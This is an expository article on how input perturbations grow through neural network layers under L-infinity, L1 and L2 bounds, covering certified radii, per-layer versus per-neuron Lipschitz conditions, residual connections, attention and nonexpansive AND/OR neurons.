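# How perturbations accumulate through the layers of a neural network under L-infinity and L1 bounds

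## Norms, nonexpansive functions and certified radii

A neural network is a function made of layers in a chain. The first layer takes the input, a vector of numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and computes a new vector. Each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Each number in a layer's output comes from one neuron. A standard neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to the result. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves all others unchanged.

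A small change to the input changes the first layer's output, which in turn changes the next layer's input. The change can shrink, persist or grow as it passes through the network. Its worst-case growth depends on how strongly each neuron can react, and on whether we measure the change at a neuron's inputs by its largest absolute entry (L-infinity) or by the sum of the absolute values of all entries (L1).

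Interest in the worst case comes from adversarial examples, inputs with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a network err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported them in deep image classifiers, where additive changes to the input that were small in Euclidean norm produced large changes at the last layer. The paper traced the instability to the chain of layers, treating each layer as a map and bounding how much that map can stretch distances. Here, a perturbation is any change Δx added to an input x, and an adversarial perturbation is the worst one of a given size. Finding it takes little computation, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it rarely arises by chance unless the noise is large. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about it, and a guarantee has to cover every perturbation up to the stated size.

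### Three norms

The size of a perturbation with many coordinates depends on the norm that measures it. For a perturbation Δx with coordinates Δxᵢ, where i runs from 1 to d, three norms matter here:

- the L1 norm, ‖Δx‖₁ = Σ|Δxᵢ|, the sum of the absolute coordinates;
- the L2 or Euclidean norm, ‖Δx‖₂ = √(Σ Δxᵢ²);
- the L-infinity norm, ‖Δx‖∞ = max|Δxᵢ|, the largest absolute coordinate.

A perturbation is ε-bounded if no coordinate changes by more than ε, in other words if ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ ε. The three norms always stand in the same order:

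‖Δx‖∞ ≤ ‖Δx‖₂ ≤ ‖Δx‖₁

The first inequality holds because the largest squared coordinate is one of the terms under the root. For the second, square the sum of the absolute coordinates: the result contains every squared coordinate, plus cross terms that are never negative. In the other direction the number of inputs comes in:

‖Δx‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖Δx‖∞

‖Δx‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖Δx‖₂

‖Δx‖₁ ≤ d · ‖Δx‖∞

The first and third inequalities follow from replacing every coordinate by the one that is largest in absolute value. The second follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the vector of absolute coordinates and a vector of ones. The factors √d and d can't be smaller, because all three inequalities become equalities when every coordinate changes by the same amount. If only one coordinate changes, all three norms are equal.

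For images these factors are large. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers most often use the ε-bounded setting, where an attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. A common ε for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a perturbation is hardly visible, because no pixel changes much. Its L-infinity norm is about 0.03, but its L2 norm can reach 1.74 and its L1 norm 96.

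### Two meanings of nonexpansive

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖Δx‖

holds for every input x and every perturbation Δx. There are two norms in this formula, one for the output and one for the input, and they need not be the same. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give each constant a double index for this reason, a notation that they call non-standard in mathematics but useful for robustness. A function is nonexpansive, in the norms that one has named, if its constant is at most 1.

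With a single output the choice of output norm drops out, because all three norms of a single number are its absolute value. Only the input norm is left to choose. Bochkanov (2020), in *On Sparse Connectivity, Adversarial Robustness, and a Novel Model*, defines two kinds of nonexpansive function on this basis. A function f with one output is L-infinity-nonexpansive if

|f(x + Δx) − f(x)| ≤ max|Δxᵢ|

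and L1-nonexpansive if

|f(x + Δx) − f(x)| ≤ Σ|Δxᵢ|

for every x and every Δx.

The L1 condition is weaker than the L-infinity condition. The output of an L-infinity-nonexpansive function changes by at most max|Δxᵢ|, which never exceeds the L1 norm Σ|Δxᵢ|, so every such function is also L1-nonexpansive. The converse is false, even for two inputs. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ satisfies the L1 condition, but if both inputs rise by 0.01, the output rises by 0.02, twice what the L-infinity condition allows.

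Bochkanov uses the example of a 32 × 32 greyscale image, which has 1,024 inputs. If every pixel changes by 0.01, the output of an L-infinity-nonexpansive function changes by at most 0.01, while the output of an L1-nonexpansive function can change by up to 1,024 × 0.01 = 10.24. Simple functions reach both limits. The value of the brightest pixel, f(x) = max xᵢ, is L-infinity-nonexpansive and rises by exactly 0.01 when every pixel does. The sum of all pixels is L1-nonexpansive and rises by 10.24. Both conditions keep the output change finite for a bounded perturbation, but only the L1 condition allows small changes at many inputs to add up. In a network with several layers, this can happen at each layer.

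### What the conditions mean for the weights

For a linear neuron, f(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, each condition turns into a simple test on the weights. The constant b cancels when one subtracts two outputs, so a perturbation changes the output by Σwᵢ·Δxᵢ. For the L-infinity norm,

|Σwᵢ·Δxᵢ| ≤ Σ|wᵢ|·|Δxᵢ| ≤ (Σ|wᵢ|) · max|Δxᵢ|

so the neuron is L-infinity-nonexpansive if Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1. The test is exact. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, up for a positive weight and down for a negative one, changes the output by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, and if the sum of absolute weights exceeds 1 this breaks the condition.

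The other two norms work the same way. In the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the change in the output by the Euclidean length of the weight vector times ‖Δx‖₂. A perturbation parallel to the weight vector reaches this bound, so the condition is √(Σwᵢ²) ≤ 1. In the L1 norm, the attacker can change the inputs by a fixed total amount and does best to put all of it on the input with the largest absolute weight, so the condition is max|wᵢ| ≤ 1.

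Three neurons on the 1,024-pixel image illustrate how much these tests differ. Within each neuron, all weights are equal and as large as its own condition permits. All three receive the same change of 0.01 at every pixel.

| Condition on the neuron | Each weight | Change of the output |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: absolute weights sum to at most 1 | 1/1,024 | 0.01 |
| L2: Euclidean length at most 1 | 1/32 | 0.32 |
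| L1: largest absolute weight at most 1 | 1 | 10.24 |

The first neuron computes the average of the pixels, and the last computes their sum. An activation function applied after the weighted sum does not amplify a perturbation if its slope is never steeper than 1. Both ReLU and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, meet this requirement. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid's maximum slope is 1/4.

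The sum of absolute weights is also central to an early explanation of adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observed that the L-infinity norm of a perturbation does not depend on the number of inputs, while the change in a linear neuron's output can grow in proportion to that number, because many small changes add up. Earlier explanations had blamed the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, but by this argument a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable too. The worst-case change is ε times the number of inputs times the average absolute weight, so it grows with the number of inputs only if the average absolute weight does not shrink at the same rate. The condition Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1 makes the average shrink at least that fast and keeps the worst-case change at or below ε, so the neuron that averages its pixels is no more sensitive with a million inputs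 than with ten.

### From a margin to a certified radius

A bound on how far the class scores can move is useful when compared with how far they must move to change the prediction. The margin m of an input is the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. The robust radius, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different prediction, or zero if the network already misclassifies the input. Finding it exactly for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so every known exact method has a worst-case running time that grows very quickly with the size of the network. One can instead compute a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the predicted class provably cannot change. It never exceeds the true distance but may be much smaller.

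For the L-infinity norm the rule is

certified radius = m / 2L

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, with the L-infinity norm at both ends. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that ‖Δx‖∞ is smaller than m/2L. Then no score changes by as much as L × m/2L = m/2. Call the highest score s. After the perturbation it is still above s − m/2. Every other score was at most s − m and has risen by less than m/2, so it is still below s − m/2. The highest score remains the highest, and the prediction stands.

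Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, consider inputs that are vectors of zeros and ones, each labelled with one of two classes. Any two different vectors are at L-infinity distance exactly 1, however many coordinates they have. The score of a class is minus the distance to the nearest labelled example of that class. This function is nonexpansive, so L = 1. At each labelled example, its own class scores 0 and the other class scores −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2. Two examples with different labels cannot both have a larger radius, because the point halfway between them is 1/2 away from each and has only one predicted class.

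In other norms the factor 2 changes. To change the prediction, the leading score and some rival must meet, which takes the least movement when each covers half of the gap m. This movement has size m/2 in the L-infinity norm. In the L2 norm its size is √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2, which gives the radius m/(√2·L) that *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves, and in the L1 norm it is m, which gives m/L. These certificates can't be ranked by their factors alone, because L is a different constant in each formula and the radii are measured in different norms. Comparing them first requires a conversion with the factors d and √d.

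No rule that uses only the margin and the Lipschitz constant can certify a larger radius. Zhang and colleagues show this in the 2022 paper with a function whose top score falls by half the margin while a rival score rises by the same amount. For a particular network, the certified radius can still be smaller than necessary, because it allows for a rival score that changes as fast as the top score. If the rival score is constant, for example, only the top score can change, and the true distance to the decision boundary may be twice the certified radius. Bounding the difference between the two scores, instead of each score separately, recovers this factor of two.

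Once L is known, the rule needs only one ordinary run of the network to find the margin and, from it, the radius. Brau and colleagues add two cautions. First, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a confidently wrong prediction can also be stable. This is why success is usually measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Second, networks built from standard layers, except attention layers, have a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown, and the margin certifies nothing without it.

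### Growth counts only against the margin

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 leaves their order unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. A perturbation now moves each score ten times as far, so the Lipschitz constant grows from L to 10L, and the margin grows from m to 10m. The certified radius is 10m / (2 × 10L) = m/(2L), the same as before. Neither the growth of the perturbation nor the margin is enough on its own to judge how robust a classifier is.

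The 10.24 from the 1,024-pixel image has to be compared with the margin between the scores. A classifier that sorts images into bright and dark could score bright by the sum of all pixel values and dark by the sum of 1 minus each pixel value. An image with an average brightness of 0.6 then gets scores of 614.4 and 409.6, a margin of 204.8. The absolute weights sum to 1,024 for both scores, so L = 1,024 and the certified radius is 204.8/2,048 = 0.1. If the scores are averages instead, both neurons are L-infinity-nonexpansive. The scores become 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2, L is 1, and the radius is again 0.1. This is also the true distance to the decision boundary, since reducing every pixel by 0.1 makes the two scores equal. The two versions are equally robust, even though a change of 0.01 per pixel can grow to 10.24 in the first and remains at most 0.01 in the second.

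*Intriguing properties of neural networks* stated that large Lipschitz bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas small bounds guarantee that there are none. The first claim is right. The second is right only if "small" means small relative to the margin, because dividing all scores by a million makes the bound tiny but leaves every adversarial example unchanged.

Growth does harm when the perturbation adds up and the evidence for the right class does not. In the bright-and-dark case, the evidence is spread over all the pixels and accumulates as fast as the perturbation. Suppose instead that the task is to tell a black image of 1,024 pixels from one with a single white pixel. The sum of the pixels differs by 1 between the two images, but a change of 0.01 at every pixel can move the sum by up to 10.24, about ten times as much. Averaging does not help, because it divides both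 numbers by 1,024. Using the brightest pixel does help, because its value also differs by 1 between the images but the same perturbation moves it by at most 0.01. Bochkanov warns that an L-infinity condition on an entire classifier may constrain it too much, since a vision system sometimes has to amplify weak signals. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not affect robustness, as the multiplication by 10 shows. It is harder to find functions that, like the maximum in this example, respond fully to the signal and only slightly to the perturbation.

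## What proofs say about stacking layers

Proofs about stacked layers bound the change in a layer's outputs by the change in its inputs, then use that output bound as the bound on the next layer's inputs. Passing the bound on this way doesn't loosen it if the output and input bounds use the same norm.

An L-infinity-nonexpansive neuron changes its output by at most max|Δxᵢ|, the largest change in any of its inputs. In a network of such neurons, if no coordinate of the input changes by more than ε, no first-layer output does either. The second layer then receives a perturbation of at most ε, so its outputs also change by at most ε. Repeating this step for each layer shows that the network's outputs change by at most ε, regardless of its depth or width.

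Under the L1 condition, by contrast, the bound grows with each layer. In a network with N inputs and N neurons per layer, a perturbation of at most ε per input has an L1 norm of at most Nε, so each neuron in the first layer changes by at most Nε. Each neuron in the second layer then has N inputs that may all have changed by Nε, and these changes can add up to N × Nε = N²ε. Bochkanov states these two bounds to show that stacking preserves the L-infinity condition but makes the L1 bound worse. Repeating the step gives a bound of N^L·ε after L layers.

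### One formula for all norms

Both results follow from the formula for the Lp norm of a perturbation Δx, which for p ≥ 1 is ‖Δx‖ₚ = (Σ|Δxᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 or L2 norm. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute value of any coordinate of Δx, hence the name L-infinity.

Suppose that a layer has M neurons, and that each of them satisfies the per-neuron bound |Δyⱼ| ≤ ‖Δx‖ₚ, where Δyⱼ is the change in the output of neuron j. The Lp norm of all the output changes together is then

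‖Δy‖ₚ = (Σ|Δyⱼ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ (M · ‖Δx‖ₚ^p)^(1/p) = M^(1/p) · ‖Δx‖ₚ

The layer can stretch a perturbation by a factor of M^(1/p), although no single neuron stretches it. This factor is M for the L1 norm, √M for the L2 norm, and 1 for the L-infinity norm, which is the limit of large p.

The factor comes from duplication. When a layer copies one number into M neurons, each neuron changes exactly as much as the number does. The L1 norm of these M changes is M times the original change, and their L2 norm is √M times the original change. Their L-infinity norm equals the original change, regardless of M.

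For a whole network with N inputs and L layers of N neurons, the perturbation starts with an Lp norm of at most N^(1/p)·ε. Each of the L − 1 layers before the last multiplies this by at most N^(1/p), and each neuron in the last layer changes by at most the Lp norm of its inputs' changes. The change in each output is therefore at most

N^(L/p) · ε

If the layers have different widths, N^L becomes the product of the number of inputs to each layer. The number of neurons in the last layer does not matter, because the bound applies to each output separately.

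The bounds for N = 1,024 and ε = 0.01 are:

| Per-neuron bound | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10.24 | 10,485.76 | about 10.7 million |
| L2 | 0.32 | 10.24 | 327.68 |
| L-infinity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

### Networks that reach the bound

No bound smaller than those in the table can hold for all networks of this kind, because equal positive weights reach every value in it. A linear neuron satisfies the Lp bound exactly when the Lq norm of its weights is at most 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) uses this relation to constrain layers with a single output. The three example neurons above have the largest equal weights that this condition allows. If all inputs to a layer of such neurons rise by the same amount, each neuron multiplies that amount by N^(1/p), so the next layer also receives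 an equal rise at every input. ReLU does not change this, because pixel values and weights are never negative.

As in the bright-and-dark classifier, the evidence here grows with the perturbation. With three layers in which every weight is 1, the output ranges up to 1.07 billion, so a change of 10.7 million is only one hundredth of the range. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) study how neuron failures affect wide networks. They exclude the network with all weights equal to 1 for a related reason. Its output grows without limit as the layers get wider, so its wider versions do not approximate any fixed function.

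In other networks, though, the perturbation outgrows the evidence at every layer. Suppose again that the evidence is a single white pixel, here the first of the 1,024. In each hidden layer, the first neuron copies the first input, and each of the other 1,023 neurons adds up the other inputs. The output neuron adds up all its inputs. All these neurons are L1-nonexpansive. The white pixel raises the output by exactly 1 at any depth. Adding 0.01 to every pixel raises it by 10.24 without a hidden layer, by about 10,465 with one, and by about 10.7 million with two. The L1 per-neuron bound therefore permits networks in which each additional layer multiplies the size of the perturbation relative to the evidence by about a thousand.

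Clipping stops the growth but gives little protection. Bochkanov works with neurons whose outputs lie between 0 (feature absent) and 1 (feature fully present). Such an output can't change by more than 1, so a later neuron that adds up 1,024 of them changes by at most 1,024 at any depth. But a change of 1 is enough to turn an absent feature into a fully present one. For example, a neuron might add up 1,024 pixels, subtract 512 and clip the result. If the pixels sum to 512, its output is 0, and raising every pixel by only 0.001 lifts it to 1. The L1 bound is useful for clipped neurons only while it stays below 1, which requires ε < 1/1,024 after one layer and ε < 1/1,048,576 after two. One step of brightness in an 8-bit image is 1/255, which already exceeds the one-layer limit.

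### Bounds on whole layers

In the table, errors grow under the L1 norm but not under the L-infinity norm. The growth comes not from the L1 norm itself but from bounding each neuron separately, which limits a layer's inputs in the L1 norm but its outputs only in the L-infinity norm. The next layer again needs an L1 bound on its inputs, and converting the L-infinity bound into an L1 bound multiplies it by N at every layer.

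A per-layer bound with the same norm on both sides needs no conversion. If every layer F satisfies

‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖₁ ≤ ‖Δx‖₁

then the L1 norm of the perturbation never rises from one layer to the next. The same argument works for any other norm. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, build their networks on this principle: if every weight matrix and every activation function is nonexpansive in a given norm, then so is the network. Should the layers have other Lipschitz constants, the constant of the whole network is at most their product. Even a small excess then matters in a deep network, since 50 layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of about 117.

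For a linear layer, the L1 condition is a limit on column sums. Write the weights as a matrix with one row for each neuron and one column for each input, so that wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to neuron j. A row sum is then the sum of the absolute weights into one neuron, and a column sum is the sum of the absolute weights out of one input. The L1 norm of the output change satisfies

Σⱼ|Σᵢ wⱼᵢ·Δxᵢ| ≤ Σᵢ |Δxᵢ| · Σⱼ|wⱼᵢ| ≤ (largest column sum) · ‖Δx‖₁

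so the layer is nonexpansive from L1 to L1 if no column sum exceeds 1. The test is exact, because changing only the input with the largest column sum turns both inequalities into equalities.

A column sum of at most 1 lets an input affect one neuron at full strength or many neurons weakly, but not all of them at full strength. The L1 per-neuron bound allows this because it only requires each weight to be at most 1 in absolute value. In a layer with N inputs and N neurons, the absolute weights can therefore add up to N² under the L1 per-neuron bound, but only to N if column sums are at most 1. Row sums of at most 1, the condition for L-infinity-nonexpansive neurons, also limit the total to N, but they restrict the weights into each neuron instead of the weights from each input.

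An ε-bounded perturbation of d inputs has an L1 norm of at most dε. In a network whose column sums are all at most 1, the changes in any layer's outputs therefore add up to at most dε, and no single output can change by more than that. The factor d appears once, when the ε-bound on the input turns into an L1 bound, and further layers add nothing. A first layer in which one neuron adds up all the inputs and every other neuron outputs zero reaches this limit, and later layers can pass the change on but not enlarge it. The corresponding bound for the L2 norm is √d·ε. After three layers of width 1,024, with ε = 0.01, the bounds on one output are:

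| Norm | Each neuron bounded separately | Each layer bounded as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | about 10.7 million | 10.24 |
| L2 | 327.68 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two columns agree for the L-infinity norm because the two kinds of bound are equivalent there. The largest output change is at most ‖Δx‖∞ exactly when every output change is. For any other norm, a nonexpansive layer consists of nonexpansive neurons, but nonexpansive neurons can form a layer with a constant of M^(1/p). Anil and colleagues encountered this difference in a proof where they wanted to compute two functions side by side in one network, by stacking one weight matrix on top of the other. With L-infinity conditions, the combined matrix still satisfies them because its rows are unchanged. With the L2 condition, it may fail even if both original matrices satisfy it. The smallest example is two neurons that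 copy the same input, which give a matrix with two entries of 1 and an L2 constant of √2.

The single factor d still weakens the guarantee considerably if the attacker may change every pixel. By the margin rule, a classifier that is nonexpansive from L1 to L1 has a certified radius of m in the L1 norm, which covers all ε-bounded perturbations with ε < m/d. For an L-infinity-nonexpansive classifier, the limit is m/2. With 1,024 pixels, the L1 classifier needs a margin 512 times as large to certify the same ε, regardless of the number of layers.

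### Changing the norm once

A network can also be designed to switch norms at a single layer. Suppose that no weight in the first layer exceeds 1 in absolute value and that no row sum in any later layer exceeds 1. Each neuron in the first layer then satisfies the L1 per-neuron bound, so no output of that layer changes by more than ‖Δx‖₁. The later layers are L-infinity-nonexpansive, so every output of the network also changes by at most ‖Δx‖₁, the same bound that holds for a single neuron. For an ε-bounded perturbation of 1,024 pixels with ε = 0.01, the limit is again 10.24 at any depth.

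Anil and colleagues prove more generally that if the first layer is nonexpansive from Lp to L-infinity and all later layers are nonexpansive from L-infinity to L-infinity, the whole network is nonexpansive in the Lp norm of its input. If the activation function sorts the neurons' values in pairs, networks restricted in this way can still approximate any single-output function that is nonexpansive in the Lp norm, as closely as desired, on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

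Physicists use deep networks with L1 bounds. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, designed one for LHCb, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN that has to decide in real time which proton collisions to keep. The network identifies particles that travel about a centimetre before they decay. An ordinary network learned to reject candidates with very large displacements, because these were mostly background in its training data. But unusually long-lived particles could be a sign of new physics, so the network's score should never fall when the displacement rises.

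The solution depends on the L1 bound limiting the slope in each input separately. If a network g changes by at most λ·‖Δx‖₁, its slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, whatever its other slopes are. Adding λxᵢ to the output for every input i that should count in favour moves those slopes into the range from 0 to 2λ, so the score can no longer fall when such an input rises. An L2 bound would instead limit the sum of the squared slopes to λ². The final score could then not be nearly flat in two such inputs at once, because g would need a slope near −λ in both, and the squares of those slopes would add up to about 2λ².

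Kitouni and colleagues guarantee the L1 bound by keeping the product of the layers' largest column sums at or below λ. The later *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) also describes the mixed condition, which limits single weights in the first layer and row sums in the layers after it. Anyone who implements this condition has to check whether the software stores the weights into one neuron as a row or as a column. The 2023 paper writes a layer as a row vector times a matrix, so the weights into one neuron form a column. Normalising the rows in that layout would limit the weights out of each neuron instead, and the proof would fail. For example, if the first layer has N neurons that each add up all N inputs, a single neuron in the second layer could add up all of their outputs, and the bound would be N²ε again.

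The position of the switch also affects how much a perturbation can grow. A layer whose neurons satisfy only the L1 per-neuron bound multiplies the limit on the perturbation by its number of inputs, while an L-infinity-nonexpansive layer leaves the limit unchanged. Bochkanov recommends putting nonexpansive layers first and a possibly less robust step only at the end. If each input to an L1-bounded last layer changes by 0.01, each neuron's output can change by at most 0.5 with 50 inputs, compared with 10.24 with 1,024 inputs.

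### Order-preserving layers

*Some relations between nonexpansive and order preserving mappings* (Crandall and Tartar, 1980) connects the L1 and L-infinity conditions through order preservation. A function F from vectors to vectors is order-preserving if raising some inputs and lowering none never lowers an output. The paper proves that if adding a constant to all inputs adds the same constant to all outputs, then F is order-preserving exactly when it is nonexpansive in the L-infinity norm. It also proves that if the outputs always have the same sum as the inputs, then F is order-preserving exactly when it is nonexpansive in the L1 norm.

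For finite vectors, the proof that an order-preserving F is nonexpansive is short. In the L-infinity case, let δ be the largest absolute coordinate of Δx. Then x + Δx lies between x − δ and x + δ in every coordinate. Since F preserves order, F(x + Δx) lies between F(x − δ) and F(x + δ). These equal F(x) − δ and F(x) + δ, because adding a constant to every input coordinate adds the same constant to every output coordinate, so no output moves by more than δ.

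In the L1 case, the proof uses the vector z that has the larger of the two inputs' values, x or y, in each coordinate. The distance between F(x) and F(y) is at most the distance from F(x) to F(z) plus the distance from F(y) to F(z). Because F(z) is at least as large as F(x) and F(y) in every coordinate and F preserves sums, these two L1 distances equal those from x to z and from y to z, which add up to ‖x − y‖₁.

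A linear layer without negative weights passes constants through unchanged if each row sums to 1, so that each neuron computes a weighted average. Such a layer preserves the sum of its inputs if each column sums to 1, so that each input distributes its whole value among the neurons. Sorting the entries of a vector also leaves constants and the sum unchanged, and it preserves the entrywise order between vectors. It is therefore nonexpansive in both norms and can serve as an activation function in either kind of network.

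*Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020) applies the L-infinity half, with a separate weight for each coordinate, to models that include the flow of calls through an emergency call centre. Each time step takes the state from earlier steps as its input, much like a very deep network that repeats one layer. The distance between two trajectories with different starting states never grows in the weighted norm, so the long-run rate at which the centre handles calls does not depend on the initial state.

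The theorem covers only some neural network layers. It does not apply to a neuron with weights 1/2 and −1/2, because adding a constant to both inputs leaves the output unchanged. This neuron is L-infinity-nonexpansive but not order-preserving. Order preservation alone does not make a layer nonexpansive, since multiplying every coordinate by 10 preserves order but makes every perturbation ten times as large.

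### Residual connections

The proofs so far assume that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, but many networks also add functions together. In the thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) gives one result for composing functions, where the Lipschitz constants multiply, and another for adding them, where the constants add.

Addition matters because of residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + f(x). If f is nonexpansive, then

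‖Δx + f(x + Δx) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ + ‖Δx‖ = 2‖Δx‖

in every norm, including L-infinity. The choice f(x) = x reaches the factor 2. Ten such blocks allow growth by a factor of 1,024, and fifty allow more than 10¹⁵. If f copies only some of the coordinates and outputs zero for the rest, the perturbation can double in every block while the evidence, in the other coordinates, stays the same. The networks for LHCb add their residual term only once, from the input directly to the final score, so the maximum slope rises from λ to 2λ and no further.

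Two changes limit the growth when f is nonexpansive. Each block can output the average (x + f(x))/2, which is also nonexpansive. Alternatively, each of L blocks can add f(x)/L instead of f(x), which limits the growth over the whole network to a factor of (1 + 1/L)^L, always less than 2.72.

Brau and colleagues describe residual layers that are nonexpansive in the L2 norm without any such scaling. In one of them, a layer with a single weight vector θ computes

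x − 2θ · ReLU(θ·x + b)/‖θ‖₂²

The layer's actual L2 constant is 1. Where ReLU outputs zero, the layer leaves x unchanged, and elsewhere it reflects x in a plane, which preserves all L2 distances. Adding the constants of the two terms would instead give 1 + 2 = 3.

This guarantee does not hold in other norms. If θ has d equal coordinates, the reflection has absolute row sums of 3 − 4/d, which is 2.996 for d = 1,024. The layer's L-infinity constant is therefore almost as large as the pessimistic sum, and an attacker who may change every input coordinate by ε can change one output by nearly 3ε.

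A related problem occurs in implicit networks, which repeat one layer until its output stops changing and add the original input again at every pass. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) describes them as networks of infinite depth and argues that non-Euclidean norms are more informative about their robustness than the L2 norm for some applications. With an L-infinity-nonexpansive layer, every pass can add another ε to the change, which can reach kε after k passes. If the row sums are at most some number a below 1, the contributions shrink from pass to pass and add up to at most ε/(1 − a), or 10ε for a = 0.9.

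### Attention

Attention, the central component of the transformer networks behind current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, and an attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average over all tokens. The layer computes the weights for each input from dot products between the tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. Changing a token therefore changes both the values being averaged and their weights.

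A case with three tokens shows what goes wrong. Let each token be a single number, with the values 0, t and −t, and let all trained weights in the layer be 1. For the first token, all three dot products are 0, so it receives the plain average of the three values, which is 0. Now raise the first token from 0 to a very small number δ. Its dot products with the other two become δt and −δt, and the average shifts towards t. To a close approximation, the new output is

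δ · (1 + 2t²)/3

The layer multiplies the change by 67 if t is 10, and by about 6,667 if t is 100. Since t has no upper limit, no constant bounds this factor for all inputs. Only one coordinate of the input changes, so the change has size δ in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and switching between them does not give a bound. Brau and colleagues report more generally that the slopes of dot-product attention are unbounded in every Lp norm.

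If the tokens cannot exceed a fixed size, the slopes are finite again. Transformers usually limit token size with layer normalization, which divides each token by the spread of its own coordinates. But as a token's coordinates get closer to equal, the divisor approaches zero and the slope of layer normalization itself grows without limit.

Researchers have therefore tried to replace the dot product. One version uses the negative squared distance between tokens, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity, replaces layer normalization with a step that only centres the values, and gives residual connections smaller weights. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard architecture for certified image classifiers.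 They consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

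## Which neurons keep an L-infinity bound, and what they can compute

If every neuron in a network is L-infinity-nonexpansive, an input perturbation of L-infinity size at most ε changes each neuron's output by at most ε, at any depth. A network with constant output also meets this bound, so the bound is useful only if nonexpansive neurons can still compute the functions a classifier needs.

Bochkanov approaches this through contour recognition, which identifies objects such as digits and traffic signs by their edges. He treats it as a combination of two logical operations, AND and OR, on features with values between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). AND detects a shape when all its parts are in place, while OR lets several variants of a part, such as an edge in slightly different positions, count as the same part.

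### The only nonexpansive AND and OR

Suppose that a function f of two inputs between 0 and 1 meets three conditions:

- it computes AND on zeros and ones, so f(1, 1) = 1 and f(0, 0) = f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 0;
- it is monotone, which means that raising an input never lowers the output;
- it is L-infinity-nonexpansive.

Bochkanov proves that f(x, y) must then be min(x, y). Bochkanov also proves that max(x, y) is the only monotone L-infinity-nonexpansive function that computes OR, where the output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three corners.

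This is a slightly shortened proof for AND. Since f is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 1) and never falls as y rises, f(0, y) = 0 for every y. Suppose x ≤ y. Lowering x to 0 is a perturbation of L-infinity norm x and brings the output to 0, so f(x, y) ≤ x. Raising both inputs to 1 is a perturbation of norm 1 − x, because x is at least as far from 1 as y is, and brings the output to 1, so f(x, y) ≥ 1 − (1 − x) = x. Therefore f(x, y) = x, the smaller input. The case y < x is the same with the inputs exchanged, and the argument also works for more than two inputs.

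The theorem for OR follows by exchanging 0 and 1. If g satisfies the conditions for OR, then 1 − g(1 − x, 1 − y) satisfies those for AND, so it must be the minimum and g must be the maximum.

Each condition rules out different functions. The corner values exclude constant functions. Without nonexpansiveness, the product xy, which falls by almost 0.02 when both inputs fall from 1 to 0.99, would also qualify. Monotonicity fixes the values along the edges of the square. Without it, min(max(x, y), max(x, 1 − y), max(1 − x, y)) would also qualify. This function is nonexpansive and correct at all four corners, but it outputs 1/2 at (0, 1/2), even though one of the two features is absent.

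The minimum is the only function that meets the conditions. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at L-infinity distance 1, and the output has to rise by 1 between them, so it must rise at the greatest permitted rate all the way. If an output of 0.9 were enough for "present", many other functions would also meet the conditions.

### What a weighted sum can and cannot do

Ordinary networks can compute AND with the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), which gives the correct output for all four pairs of binary inputs. The neuron is L1-nonexpansive because both weights are 1, but it is not L-infinity-nonexpansive, because lowering both inputs from 1 to 0.99 lowers the output by 0.02. With d inputs, the neuron becomes ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 1)), and small changes to the inputs add up, as in the clipped sum of 1,024 pixels above.

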